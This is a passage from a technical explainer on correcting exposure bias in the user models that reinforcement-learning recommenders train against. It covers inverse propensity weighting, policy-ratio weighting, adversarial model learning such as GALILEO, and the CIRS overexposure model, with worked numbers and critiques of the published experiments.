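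Both methods could miss errors that correction has moved to rarely exposed items. When the choice is limited, a song that the user model badly overrates is available to only about one listener in a hundred. The completed table includes every song for every listener, but it relies on about 54 random ratings per song and has its own errors. Separate results for items with few logged ratings would have shown where the remaining overrating was, but Huang and colleagues don't report them.

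### When the bias is weak

Huang and colleagues used a number α to vary the strength of the bias in the synthetic data. At α = 1 the recording probabilities are those in the worked example, and at α = 0 every rating has a 5 per cent chance of entering the log. Values in between mix the two sets of probabilities.

The correction produced better policies when α was above 0.5. With weaker bias, it made little difference over five turns and gave worse policies over ten. Huang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the weights added variance and that large weights on low ratings made the user model predict ratings that were too low.

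The size of the weights gives some reason for doubt. At α = 1, they range from 1.7 to 48. At α = 0.2, the same formula gives a range of only 6 to 23, and at α = 0 all correct weights are equal. The weights should therefore add the most noise at α = 1, where the correction helped. But weak bias leaves less for the correction to remove, so even a little noise could outweigh the benefit. Measuring the predictions for low-rated items over many simulated logs would help settle the matter.

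Both user models had their highest click accuracy at α = 0.4, when the log was somewhat biased. This may be because only 9 per cent of the true ratings are above 3. A log with a larger share of high ratings has more examples of what people like, and the weights can correct that share.

Later work with SOFA shows that a finding from one dataset may not hold on another. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (*State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation*, 2022) compared ways of turning a user's history into the numbers that a policy takes as input. An earlier study had found that a method called attention worked best. This held in SOFA with Yahoo!R3 but not with Coat. At the time, they knew of no other public datasets with the random ratings that such a simulator needs.

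### Propensities that depend on the item and the rating

A rating's chance of entering the log may depend on both the song and the rating itself. Huang and colleagues (2024) extend naive Bayes to this case by estimating a separate propensity for each combination of item i and rating r:

P(recorded | r, i) = P(r, i | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(r, i)

The difficulty is that there is little random data. Yahoo!R3 has 1,000 songs and five possible ratings, so there are 5,000 combinations to estimate from about 2,700 random ratings. Only about 70 of those ratings are 5s, so most songs have none. For those songs, the estimated P(5, i) is zero, and the formula divides by zero.

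Huang and colleagues solve this by adding a constant to every count, a technique called smoothing. The best setting on Yahoo!R3 added 10 to each count in the log and 2 to each count in the random sample. This makes the propensities usable but builds in an assumption. Suppose one song has 240 logged 5s and another has 40, and neither has a 5 in the random sample. The smoothed formula estimates that a 5 on the first song is five times as likely to enter the log as a 5 on the second, because their smoothed log counts are 250 and 50. After weighting, the first song has 1.2 times as many 5s as the second, down from 6 times as many.

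That is right if the first song simply had more listeners who were willing to rate it. If more people love it, the weights remove a true difference that a policy needs to pick the better song. The random sample can correct this only for songs that have enough ratings in that sample.

On Yahoo!R3, part of the combined weights' small lead over rating weights came from a more stable training procedure, which updates the user and item parameters in turn. When both kinds of weights were used with that procedure, basing the weights on the item as well as the rating lowered the mean squared error from 0.976 to 0.963 on Yahoo!R3 and from 1.172 to 1.102 on Coat. A variational autoencoder, a more flexible neural network, reached 1.139 on Coat without any weights, which was lower than matrix factorisation with rating weights. A better user model can therefore sometimes replace a correction, though the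 autoencoder did much worse than the weighted models on Yahoo!R3, with an error of 1.418.

In their KuaiRec simulation, Huang and colleagues also varied how much selection depended on the item and how much on the rating. Weights based on only one of these factors worked well when that factor was the main cause of selection and poorly otherwise. The combined weights gave results close to those with true propensities throughout, and did slightly worse than rating weights only when selection depended almost entirely on the rating. They seem safer when developers don't know what causes selection, at least if the cause is some mixture of these two factors. The experiments included no policies, so the effect on exploitable error is unknown.

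### Propensities that change over time

An item's chance of being shown also changes over time, for example when a service promotes a new release. Suppose an app has 1,000 users and shows a news clip to 500 of them in its first week and ten in its second. The 1,000 users would watch 0.8 of the clip on average in the first week and 0.2 in the second. The logged average is 0.79. Using a single propensity for the clip gives every response the same weight, so the average stays at 0.79. Weights of 2 for the first week and 100 for the second bring it to 0.5, which is correct for the two weeks together. But a policy choosing clips in the second week needs the second-week average of 0.2, and a user model can provide it only if time is one of its inputs.

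*Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (Huang, Long et al., 2026) proposes TIPS, a method for logs that record clicks but not what the service showed. For each click, TIPS assumes that the user also saw the item most similar to the clicked one, a currently popular item, and the clicked item at a slightly different time. It trains a neural network to distinguish these pairs from randomly drawn ones and uses the network's score as the propensity.

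The weight on a click is

exp(−μ × time since the user's previous click) / propensity

with a lower limit on the propensity to prevent extreme weights. The numerator reduces the weight of clicks that follow a long gap, so this is no longer pure inverse propensity scoring, and the proof above doesn't apply to it. TIPS also treats the three assumed showings as items that the user saw and didn't click. If the service never showed the similar item, the model learns a dislike that nobody expressed, and does so for an item close to the user's known taste.

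Huang, Long and colleagues tested TIPS on films, music and books by checking how often a user's next item appeared among a model's top ten. On one set of MovieLens ratings, TIPS raised this share from 49.5 to 55.6 per cent for an attention-based model. Removing the time information lowered the share by only 0.1 percentage points for that model, and by 0.4 and 1.3 points for two others. Without the inverse weights, the attention-based model still reached 53.6 per cent, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from other parts of the method.

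The next item in a log is also one that the user had the chance to see, so a model can score better on this test by predicting exposure as well as preference. Without ratings of randomly exposed items, the test can't separate the two. Huang, Long and colleagues cite as evidence for TIPS that its propensities are clearly higher for items that users went on to choose than for random items. But an estimate that rises with a user's interest measures more than exposure, and dividing by it would reduce the weight of the items that the user likes most.

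## Weighting toward the items the new policy will choose

Inverse propensity scoring aims for equal accuracy on every user-item pair, but a policy chooses only some of them. A policy that picks from 100 of KuaiRand's 7,551 videos depends on the model's accuracy for little more than 1 per cent of the pairs that the weighted loss covers. Developers can instead weight the logged data to resemble what the new policy would show.

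### The ratio between two policies

Write π(i | s) for the probability that the new policy shows item i in state s, and π_b(i | s) for the same probability under the logging policy. Each logged response gets the weight

ω = π(i | s) / π_b(i | s)

The logging policy shows item i a fraction π_b of the time, so weighting each response by ω = π / π_b gives the item a share of π_b × π / π_b = π on average. The weighted log therefore matches the new policy's proportions on average, provided that the service stores every response. If the new policy picked all items with equal probability, ω would be proportional to 1/π_b, which is uniform inverse weighting. If it matched the logging policy, every weight would be 1.

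Take the cooking, football, news and opera videos again, and suppose the logging policy drew them in the proportions found in the log. Model A overrates opera, so a policy trained on it might show opera 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The average distance between prediction and true reward then depends on what we average over:

| Average over | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
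| The log | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| All four videos equally | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| The new policy's choices | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The last row shows Model A's flaw most clearly, but it depends on the true rewards, which developers don't know. They have only five logged opera responses, which average 0.75. Weighting for equal accuracy on the four videos gives each of these responses a weight of 50, and weighting for the new policy's choices gives each a weight of 140. With either weighting, Model A's prediction for opera looks right and Model B's looks far too low. The policy shows opera because the user model overrates it. Showing opera then raises the weight on the five responses, which are high by chance, and this keeps the prediction at 0.75.

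The same loop would help if the log held 500 opera responses averaging 0.30 and the model predicted 0.75 only because it treated opera like a more popular kind of video. The extra weight on those responses would then pull the prediction down toward 0.30, reducing the error that the policy was exploiting.

### Ratios over a whole session

A user's response to the tenth video can depend on the nine before it, so the weight at step t has to correct for every choice up to that point:

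ω₀:ₜ = ω₀ × ω₁ × … × ωₜ

The probabilities of the user's responses cancel out of the product, because a user with a given history responds to a given item the same way whichever policy chose it. If the ratio is 2 at each of ten steps, the product is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Suppose the old recommender chose between cooking and football videos with equal probability at every step, and the new policy always shows cooking. A logged session's weight doubles with each cooking video and drops to zero at the first football video. In a log of 10,000 sessions, only about ten would show cooking at each of the first ten steps, so the user model would learn about the tenth step from those sessions alone.

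A common remedy is to cap the product. With a cap of 5, the weight of an all-cooking session stops growing at the third step. The tenth step has about 0.5 per cent of its intended influence, because the one session in 1,024 that still counts has a weight of 5 instead of 1,024. The cap reduces noise by removing most of the influence of late steps, which make reinforcement learning worthwhile.

The weights also go out of date, because each training update changes π. A user model fitted for the previous policy may be accurate about cooking when the updated policy has started recommending pottery.

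### Refitting the user model as the policy learns

Zou, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, deal with both problems in FeedRec, a recommender for endless product feeds. Its user model predicts the shopper's response (such as a click, a purchase or a skip), the time spent on the item, whether the shopper leaves, and how many days pass before the next visit. The loss adds up the errors on these four predictions, written δₜ for step t, over n logged sessions:

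Σₜ γᵗ × (1/n) Σ min(ω₀:ₜ, c) × δₜ

The inner sum runs over sessions, and the cap c is 5. The policy is a deep Q-network, as in the SOFA experiments.

FeedRec first fits the user model to the log. It then repeatedly simulates sessions with the current policy, stores them in a buffer along with logged steps, updates the policy from the buffer, and refits the user model with weights for the changed policy. In the published pseudocode, the refitting step draws from the same buffer, including the simulated sessions. Taken literally, the user model partly learns from its own predictions, so a false prediction of 0.9 for pottery would become training data.

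The weights require the logging policy's probabilities, π_b. The JD.com shopping log contains the old recommender's ranking score for each item, and Zou and colleagues use that score as π_b. This is correct only if the old recommender drew items with probabilities equal to their scores. If it instead displayed the highest-scoring items, the scores are not those probabilities and the weights are wrong.

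They trained on 15 days of the log and tested on the next two. FeedRec reached 4.03 clicks per session, compared with 2.51 for ranking items by the user model's predicted clicks and 1.82 for a similar policy network trained directly on the log. They did not run a live test. The scores are averages of logged rewards, weighted by the same kind of capped ratio, so they can't reveal errors on items missing from the log.

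These scores are harder to trust because a version of FeedRec rewarded only for clicks got 2.62 clicks per session, while one rewarded only for bringing shoppers back sooner got 3.72. Either training on clicks ended far from the best policy or the scoring is unreliable. The experiments also didn't include a version of FeedRec without the weights, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed.

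*Pseudo Dyna-Q*, a 2020 follow-up by Zou, Xia and colleagues, comes closer to answering that. It uses the same capped weights and alternation, but refits the user model only on logged data. It also proves an upper limit on the user model's error under the new policy. The limit rises with a measure of distance between the two policies. At each step, this distance is 1 less than the average ratio under the new policy. For the policy that always shows cooking, it is 1 at the first step and 1,023 at the tenth.

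To keep the policy closer to the log, Pseudo Dyna-Q adds a term to the loss that pulls the predicted reward of every logged pair toward the maximum, with a small strength λ of 0.01. If the user model could fit each pair separately, a pair with a logged click rate of 0.5 would get the prediction

(0.5ω + λ) / (ω + λ)

With a ratio of 1, this is 0.505, so the extra term hardly matters. With a ratio of 0.001, it is 0.95. The term therefore makes a logged item look attractive when the policy rarely chooses it. If the policy returns to the item, the ratio rises and the logged responses dominate again. In principle, this can lead the policy to try such items again, but the predictions for them are deliberately wrong in the meantime.

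The tests used simulators built from two shopping logs, Taobao and Retailrocket. In each simulator, matrix factorisation supplied the "true" click probabilities, and simulated shoppers stayed longer if they liked the items and the selection was varied. Zou and colleagues generated a training log with a logging policy of their own, trained three versions on it, and counted clicks per session in the simulator after 10,000 and 20,000 rounds of training (epochs):

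| Version | Taobao, 10,000 | Taobao, 20,000 | Retailrocket, 10,000 | Retailrocket, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain user model, fitted separately | 2.12 | 1.78 | 2.02 | 2.25 |
| Weighted and refitted | 2.43 | 2.58 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| Weighted and refitted, with the extra term | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.99 | 2.81 |

Part of the gain from the first row to the second comes from longer sessions, but the choices also improved. After 20,000 epochs, the share of shown items that shoppers clicked rose from 57 to 66 per cent on Taobao and from 76 to 80 per cent on Retailrocket. The plain version got worse with more training on Taobao, as we would expect if the policy was finding the errors of a fixed user model, but this is weak evidence because the plain version got better on Retailrocket.

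The second version differs from the first in both weighting and alternation, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The experiment was also an easy test for ratio weights. Sessions averaged three or four items, so few ratios were multiplied together, and the logging policy gave every item a non-zero probability that the experimenters knew exactly.

### Preparing for the worst policy

Another way to handle a moving target is to prepare for every policy that training might produce. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, look for the user model M with the smallest loss under the least favourable policy β in a class Π:

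min over M, max over β in Π, of E[ω_β × loss of M]

E is the average over the log, and ω_β is the ratio for policy β. If the squared error in predicted reward averages at most 0.04 under every policy in the class, none of them can have an exploitable error above 0.2, the square root of 0.04.

Their ratio compares how often each policy reaches a state and takes an action there, regardless of the steps that led to it. This can greatly reduce the noise. If the state in the cooking example held only the category of the last video, the ratio at the tenth step would be 4. FeedRec's state holds the whole history, so the ratio would still be 1,024.

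Chen, Yu and colleagues derive an approximation of what the worst policy would do, because finding that policy directly would mean trying policies in the real world. They penalise policies for concentrating on a few actions, since the worst one would otherwise always take the single action whose outcome the model predicts least accurately. The approximate worst policy visits a state-action pair in proportion to the sum of the distance between the predicted and true distributions of outcomes and the randomness of the true outcome. The randomness term is a drawback for recommenders, because a video that half its viewers love and half skip gets extra weight even if the user model predicts exactly that split.

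Their algorithm, GALILEO, estimates the distance with two neural networks called *discriminators*, which learn to tell real data from simulated data. One takes the state, the action and the outcome as input, and the other takes only the state and the action. GALILEO compares their scores to gauge how unrealistic the model's outcomes look, and gives real data more weight where they look unrealistic.

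In a synthetic control task, the logging policy took smaller actions when the outcome was already high, so a plain model could wrongly predict that larger actions lower the outcome. When 5 per cent of the actions included a random disturbance of up to 0.05, the prediction error was 37.5 for the plain model, 32.0 with uniform inverse weights and 6.2 with GALILEO. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the errors were 14.3, 5.5 and 5.0, so inverse weighting worked about as well as GALILEO when the logged actions varied more. The true response was also linear, so a model that learned the right slope from a narrow range of actions could extend it to every other action. A recommender's user model has no similar rule for predicting viewers' responses to opera from their responses to cooking.

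Chen, Yu and colleagues also trained policies for three simulated robots without the usual penalties that keep policies away from uncertain predictions. They scaled the scores so that a policy trained on the true simulator would get 100. Policies averaged 51.1 when trained on GALILEO's models, 21.1 on plain models and 19.7 on models with uniform inverse weights. They say inverse weighting scored low because it makes the model accurate for a policy that acts at random, whereas training passes through many other policies. These sessions ran for at most 40 steps. Over the standard 1,000 steps, no model produced a reasonable policy.

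The comparison may be unfair to inverse weighting. The paper's formula meant to avoid extreme weights replaces each propensity with the smaller of itself and 0.05, which leaves the smallest propensities, and so the largest weights, unchanged. Unless this is a misprint for "larger", the inverse-weighted models trained on very noisy weights.

GALILEO is the only method here that has been tested live, although not in recommendation. The test took place on a food-delivery platform that pays couriers an extra allowance at certain hours so that they pick up orders quickly. Its experts had raised the allowance when couriers were scarce, and plain models fitted to the log predicted that higher allowances would reduce the supply of couriers in most of the six test cities. GALILEO's models predicted an increase in all six. The platform split each city into two groups, using allowances planned with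 GALILEO's model in one and keeping the experts' policy in the other. Over 14 days, the share of orders picked up within five minutes rose by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points relative to the experts' group.

This is good evidence that the model helped with planning. It's weaker evidence for aiming at the worst policy, because no group received allowances planned with a plain or inverse-weighted model. The action is also a single amount of money with a roughly predictable effect, unlike a choice among thousands of items.

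### Lowering the reward of unfamiliar sessions

Discriminators can also adjust the policy's rewards. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (Bai, Guan and Wang, 2019) proposes IRecGAN, in which a discriminator estimates the probability that a session came from the log rather than the simulation. IRecGAN multiplies each simulated reward by this probability. It also uses the probability to fit the user model, so that simulated sessions come to resemble logged ones.

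An ideal discriminator would give a session the score

P_log / (P_log + P_sim)

where the two terms are the session's probabilities in the log and in the simulation. If a session with pottery is nine times as common in the simulation as in the log, its score is 0.1, and the predicted reward of 0.9 shrinks to 0.09. Ratio weighting moves the user model's accuracy toward the new policy's choices, whereas this rescaling moves the policy back toward the old one's. It can stop the policy from exploiting pottery. But it would shrink the reward just as much if users really loved pottery, since the score measures how familiar a session looks and not whether the predicted reward is right.

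Bai and colleagues tested IRecGAN on a shopping log by reordering recommendation lists that users had already seen. Users had clicked 35.1 per cent of the items it ranked in the top ten. The figure was 34.1 per cent for a policy trained on logged and simulated sessions without a discriminator, and 33.3 per cent for one trained on the log alone. Adding importance ratios to the log-only training lowered its figure to 28.1 per cent, which they attribute partly to noise. Those ratios weighted the policy's own training, not the fitting of a user model, but the drop suggests how much harm noisy ratios can do even in sessions of about three steps. The test favours methods that stay close to the log, because it includes only items that the old recommender had shown.

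### Choosing a target

As with propensities, the choice of weights matters mainly when the user model is restricted or the responses are few.

Uniform weighting trains the user model to be accurate even on items that no sensible policy would choose. If everybody dislikes a video, the model's prediction only has to be low enough that the policy doesn't choose the video. Predicting 0.15 instead of 0.05 doesn't change the recommendations, yet the uniform loss counts this error as much as an error of the same size on a video near the top of the ranking.

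Weighting toward the current policy avoids this waste but can leave good items undiscovered. Suppose 400 logged responses to a pottery video average 0.9, but the user model predicts 0.3 because viewers dislike most other craft videos. If the policy almost never shows pottery, those responses get weights near zero, and refitting barely raises the prediction. Exploitable error stays low, but users miss a video they would have enjoyed. Overestimates are easier to fix because when the prediction for a neglected item drifts too high, the policy starts to choose it, its weight rises, and the next refit can correct the prediction from the log.

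I expect weighting toward the current policy to reduce exploitable error in recommenders more than uniform weighting does, as long as the items that policy chooses most often have plenty of logged responses. None of these experiments tests that directly, because Pseudo Dyna-Q has no uniformly weighted version and GALILEO's comparison with inverse weighting used robots.

Neither target supplies responses to items that the old policy never showed. Developers can detect this problem from the ratios, which should average 1 over the log if the old policy could have shown everything the new one shows. If 40 per cent of the new policy's picks are items that the old one never showed, the expected average falls to 0.6 at the first step and to about 0.006 by the tenth. The average can also be low by chance, when a small log misses the rare sessions with very large weights. Capping lowers the average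 too, so developers have to run this check before capping.

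## CIRS: separating a user's interest from the effect of repetition

Weighting changes how much each logged response counts, but it can't add a cause that the user model leaves out. Suppose someone watches 0.9 of a cooking video at the start of a session and 0.5 of an equally good one after several others like it. A user model that takes only the user and the video as input makes the same prediction both times. Weighting moves that prediction somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, but a policy trained on it still isn't penalized for showing one cooking video after another.

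CIRS (counterfactual interactive recommender system) adds the missing cause, which Gao and colleagues call the *overexposure effect*. This is the fall in a user's satisfaction when a recommender shows similar items repeatedly within a short time. It is separate from exposure bias, which concerns how often each response enters the log. They use it to measure a "filter bubble", in which a recommender narrows its choices to a user's main interest. "Counterfactual" refers to asking whether a user would still enjoy an item if the recommender had already shown many like it.

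The policy trains on the CIRS user model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

### Two causes of satisfaction

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In an ordinary user model, the user and the item determine satisfaction directly. Gao and colleagues instead draw two paths to satisfaction. The first runs from the user and the item through *intrinsic interest*, which raises satisfaction and does not depend on what the user has just seen. The second runs from the item through an overexposure effect, which lowers satisfaction and depends on what the recommender showed before.

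The log contains neither interest nor the overexposure effect, only a response such as the fraction watched. CIRS therefore assumes a formula that connects them:

predicted satisfaction = ŷ / (1 + e)

Here ŷ is the interest predicted by DeepFM and e is the overexposure effect. If e is 0, satisfaction equals interest, and if e is 1, satisfaction is half of interest. Suppose a user watched 0.45 of a video when e was 0.8. The formula then gives an interest of 0.81, with repetition accounting for the difference. An ordinary user model would fit the 0.45 directly and underrate the video for a user who hadn't just watched several like it.

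The effect is a sum over the items that the user saw earlier:

e = α × β × Σ exp(−(time since earlier item / τ) × distance to earlier item)

The number α is the user's sensitivity to repetition, and β is higher for items that people tire of quickly. Gao and colleagues suggest that a pop song would have a higher β than classical music. CIRS learns α, β and ŷ from the log, and the developers set τ, which controls how fast the effect fades. For videos, the distance is the number of category tags, such as food or sports, that one video has and the other lacks.

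The formula multiplies time by distance, so an earlier video's contribution shrinks over time only if the two videos being compared have different tags. If their tags are the same, their distance is zero and the exponential equals 1 however long ago the user saw the earlier video.

### Recomputing the effect in a simulated session

In the log, e depends on the order in which the old recommender showed its items. The new policy will choose a different order. CIRS therefore performs what researchers in causal inference call an *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a chosen value instead of letting its usual causes determine it. The chosen value comes from the policy's own simulated session:

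e* = γ* × α × β × Σ exp(−(steps since earlier item / τ*) × distance to earlier item)

The predicted interest and the values of α and β carry over from the log. The scale factor γ* is new and unrelated to the discount factor γ. Gao and colleagues fix γ* at 10. They also replace τ with a separate value, τ*.

In this invented session, the user's α is 0.2, every video's β is 0.1, and τ* is one step. The policy has shown a football clip and then two cooking videos. For the fourth step, it compares another cooking video with a pottery video. Each video has a single tag, so videos from different categories are a distance of 2 apart.

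For the new cooking video, the two earlier cooking videos contribute 1 each and the football clip contributes exp(−6), or 0.0025, for a sum of about 2.00. Multiplying this sum by 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 gives an effect of 0.40, so the reward is 0.90 / 1.40. For the pottery video, the three earlier videos contribute only 0.16 in total.

| Video | Predicted interest | Effect | Reward | Reward if γ* were 1 |
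|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Pottery | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The immediate reward favours pottery, although the user is more interested in cooking. With a scale factor of 1, it would favour cooking.

### The errors that CIRS leaves in place

Gao and colleagues call CIRS unbiased, but they define bias as a user model's failure to consider that users get bored. They distinguish CIRS from causal methods that remove the influence of a confounder (a common cause of exposure and response).

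The interest term is an ordinary DeepFM model trained without propensity weights. If the only people who responded to an opera video are five opera fans, DeepFM can still predict 0.75 for everybody else. Dividing by 1 + e barely changes this prediction when the session has contained no opera. β for that video is also estimated from those five responses.

CIRS may even lead a policy toward such errors. Suppose the formula describes the user in the example correctly, but the true interest in pottery is 0.2 instead of 0.7. A policy trained on plain DeepFM predictions would choose cooking, with a predicted reward of 0.90 and an actual reward of 0.64, an exploitable error of 0.26. A policy trained on the CIRS reward would choose pottery, with a predicted reward of 0.68 and an actual reward of 0.19, an error of 0.48. CIRS removes the error from repetition, but the policy now picks an item for which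 the user's interest is badly overestimated.

CIRS doesn't necessarily increase exploitable error, because an item that is new to the session can still have thousands of responses in the log. A policy could alternate between cooking and football, for example, without choosing anything obscure. Whether the error increases depends on how many different items with reliable predictions the policy can choose from.

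The loss used for the Kuaishou data may itself add exposure bias. It trains the model to predict higher satisfaction for a logged item than for a sampled "negative" item, and the published formula doesn't include the fraction of the video that the user watched. If the sample contains videos that the user never saw, the model learns to rank them low, much like a model that treats every blank in a click log as a dislike.

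### Whether repetition causes the drop

The case for CIRS starts with a study of Kuaishou logs covering 7,176 users and 34,215,294 views. Gao and colleagues found that satisfaction fell as users saw more similar content, and concluded that overexposure harms the user's experience. The study is observational, so users who saw more repetition may have differed from the others in other ways.

Session habits are one such difference. Suppose 1,000 views come from attentive viewers, who watch 0.8 of each video, and 1,000 come from idle scrollers, who watch 0.4. Idle scrollers get through more videos, so 60 per cent of their views follow a similar recent video, compared with 20 per cent for attentive viewers. The views that follow a similar video average 0.50 and the others average 0.67. Repetition appears to lower satisfaction by 0.17, although it has no effect in this example.

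The CIRS formula is open to the same mistake because it measures time in seconds. Someone who is tired or distracted skips videos sooner, so the gaps between videos shrink and e rises. The model can then attribute a fall in viewing to repetition when tiredness caused it. The learned values of α are higher for more active users. Gao and colleagues explain that active users have probably seen more similar content and so get bored more easily, but these users may just swipe faster.

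Confounding can also hide a real effect of repetition. If a recommender shows more cooking videos whenever a user is enjoying them, repetition will coincide with high satisfaction.

Gao and colleagues (2023) recognise part of this problem. They studied 27,285 Kuaishou users over a month in 2022 and measured whether people who used the app one day came back the next. They calculated each user's repeat rate by dividing the number of videos watched in a day by the number of categories, so 20 videos from three categories give 6.67. Active users have more chances to see repeats and are also more likely to return, so Gao and colleagues compared users with similar numbers of daily views. In nearly all these groups, users with higher repeat rates were less likely to return.

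This is better evidence than the first study provides, but other explanations are possible. Among people who watch 100 videos a day, those who see few categories may have narrow tastes that the app serves badly. The app may also have less data about them and default to a few popular categories. A similar pattern in music logs from Last.fm is harder to interpret, because listeners choose many of those songs themselves, including the repeats.

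Experiments make the general idea more plausible. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reviews research in which people saw an image from a search engine six times for ten seconds each. Their self-reported happiness fell by 1.75 to 7.75 points on a 100-point scale. However, this research repeated the same image rather than showing different videos from one category. *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) reports an online test of a recommender that showed fewer videos of the same category in quick succession, and interprets the results as strong evidence of reduced fatigue. Changing what real users see is closer to an intervention than studying old logs, but a new recommender changes more than the amount of repetition.

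A more direct experiment would show each user a fixed set of videos in random order, so that similar videos appeared close together only by chance. The difference in viewing time between similar videos shown close together and those shown far apart would measure the effect of repetition that α and β are supposed to capture.

### KuaiRec, KuaiEnv and the quitting rule

Gao and colleagues tested CIRS in two environments that stand in for real users. One is KuaiEnv, which they built from the KuaiRec data.

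To collect the nearly complete table of responses in *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) selected users and videos that already had many recorded responses between them, then spent 15 days inserting the missing videos into those users' feeds. This filled 99.6 per cent of the table. Most of the remaining gaps are videos from creators whom the user had blocked. The separate training log has about 12.5 million responses from 7,176 users to 10,728 videos and excludes every user-video pair in the test table.

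Testing recommenders on partial data can change how they rank, a serious problem that the complete table avoids. Gao, Chen and colleagues hid parts of the table and compared eight recommenders, four of which also ask users what kinds of video they want. The ranking changed with the share of responses the researchers kept and how they chose them. Filling the gaps with estimates fixed this only in some cases, which is a reason for caution about SOFA's completed tables.

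KuaiEnv is still a mild test of errors on rarely exposed items. The training log has about 1,170 responses per video on average, and the table's makers acknowledge that it favours popular videos because they selected for overlap. They compared its users and videos with those of the whole platform on six features each and found no significant differences. The features included a user's location and a video's type of background music, but they did not include how much a user watches or how popular a video is.

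KuaiEnv treats the fraction of a video that a user watched as the user's fixed interest. This is hard to reconcile with the theory behind CIRS, because if repetition lowers satisfaction, it also lowered some of the watch fractions in the table.

The other environment, VirtualTaobao, simulates shoppers on the retail site Taobao. Each recommendation is a list of 27 numbers between 0 and 1, and the environment returns a satisfaction score from 0 to 10. Its "true" responses come from another learned model, so KuaiEnv is the more convincing test.

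Neither environment originally reacted to repetition. Gao and colleagues therefore added a rule under which simulated users get bored and quit:

- *In KuaiEnv*, the session ends if enough of the last N videos share a tag with the new one. In the main test N was 1, so a session ended when two videos in a row shared a tag. (The paper's wording, "more than" one of the last one, can't be meant literally.)
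- *In VirtualTaobao*, the session ends if the new item is too close to any of the last five. The minimum distance in the main test was 3.0.

Until the user quits, satisfaction equals interest. Afterwards it is zero.

Gao and colleagues argue that real users leave when recommendations become monotonous, as their log study suggested. VirtualTaobao, an earlier simulator, set the length of each session in advance, so a recommender could not keep a shopper there longer. Making simulated users leave when recommendations become monotonous also prevents a policy from scoring highly by repeating a few favourites forever.

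These are reasonable aims, but the rule builds in the hypothesis that CIRS is supposed to support. A policy that avoids similar items will do well in an environment that penalizes similar items, whether or not real people mind them. The rule does differ from the CIRS formula, though. In the main KuaiEnv test, a policy could alternate between cooking and football without penalty, whereas the formula would discount both more and more over the session. CIRS was therefore tested under a rule that its rewards only roughly matched.

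Later researchers still use environments of this kind. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses one based on KuaiRand in which repeated tags end the session, and cautions that its scores come from a model of user feedback, not observed engagement. Session length can decide which method wins. In the KuaiRec results of *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), the proposed method averaged 0.637 per video, compared with 0.800 for TD3, a standard algorithm. It still collected more in total (10.5 against 8.8) because its sessions lasted 16.4 rounds instead of 11.0.

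### Results with and without the causal part

The most useful comparison is between CIRS and a version without the overexposure effect, whose policy trains on predicted interest alone. Gao and colleagues also tested simpler recommenders that don't plan ahead. These mostly chose items at random in proportion to predicted interest, or picked the item with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. Some used user models corrected for exposure or popularity bias, including one with IPS weights.

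| Test | VirtualTaobao | KuaiEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions (up to 50 or 100 rounds) | CIRS best | CIRS best |
| Short sessions (up to 10 or 30 rounds) | CIRS similar to the version without the causal part | CIRS ahead of the version without it |
| Very sensitive users | CIRS level with or behind simpler methods | CIRS level with or behind simpler methods |

In the long sessions, most of the simpler methods got more satisfaction per recommendation than CIRS, but their users soon quit. This shows the value of planning ahead under the quitting rule, though CIRS without its causal part could also plan ahead.

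In VirtualTaobao, that version became unstable and got worse with further training. We would expect this if the policy was exploiting a user model in which repetition never reduces a user's interest.

The KuaiEnv result is harder to explain by repetition. After about 160 rounds of training, both versions kept their users for the full 100 recommendations, so the policy without the causal part had also learned to avoid repeated tags. Because the sessions were equally long, any remaining lead for CIRS had to come from more satisfying videos, even though the formula was meant to prevent boredom. Perhaps the discount made the policy try more categories and find better ones, or perhaps accounting for repetition improved the estimates of interest. Comparing predicted with true interest for the videos each policy chose would help distinguish these explanations, and KuaiRec contains the responses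 needed.

For the short sessions in VirtualTaobao, Gao and colleagues also reduced the minimum distance from 3.0 to 1.0. If the 27 numbers that describe an item were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random items would typically be about 2.1 apart. A minimum of 3.0 would make users quit after almost any pair of items, while a minimum of 1.0 would rarely make them quit. CIRS lost its advantage under the milder rule. The shorter session limit may also have contributed, since it leaves less time for repetition to build up.

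### Users who are very sensitive to repetition

Gao and colleagues then made simulated users less patient by raising the minimum distance in VirtualTaobao and the number of earlier videos that count in KuaiEnv. Once either setting reached 4, CIRS did no better than simpler methods and sometimes did worse. At 5, it couldn't beat recommenders that sampled from the predictions of a basic user model. The researchers suggest that such impatient users leave before a policy trained by reinforcement learning can benefit from exploring.

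In VirtualTaobao's strictest setting, every session ends by the third item, whatever the policy chooses. If three items were all at least 5 apart, their three squared distances would add up to at least 75, but each item is described by 27 numbers between 0 and 1, so the sum can't exceed 54. A method that gives up immediate satisfaction for a longer session can therefore only do worse in this setting, so this result is not evidence against the CIRS formula.

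The same explanation doesn't apply to KuaiEnv. Each of its videos has one to four of 31 tags, so a policy can show six videos in a row without repeating a tag if it finds enough suitable ones. Yet CIRS, which was designed for users who dislike repetition, lost its advantage when that dislike was strongest.

The 2023 paper also uses a window of four videos by default. When Gao and colleagues varied the window, the ranking of methods changed again. Other methods that trained on a user model beat their new method when only the last video counted, but the new method beat them when more than three did. Which method appears best therefore depends on how patient the simulated users are, which the environment's designers chose rather than measured.

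### The scale and decay used in training

When training the policy, Gao and colleagues use γ* to adjust the scale of the overexposure effect fitted to the log. They set γ* to 10 in all their experiments and search for good values of τ and τ* separately.

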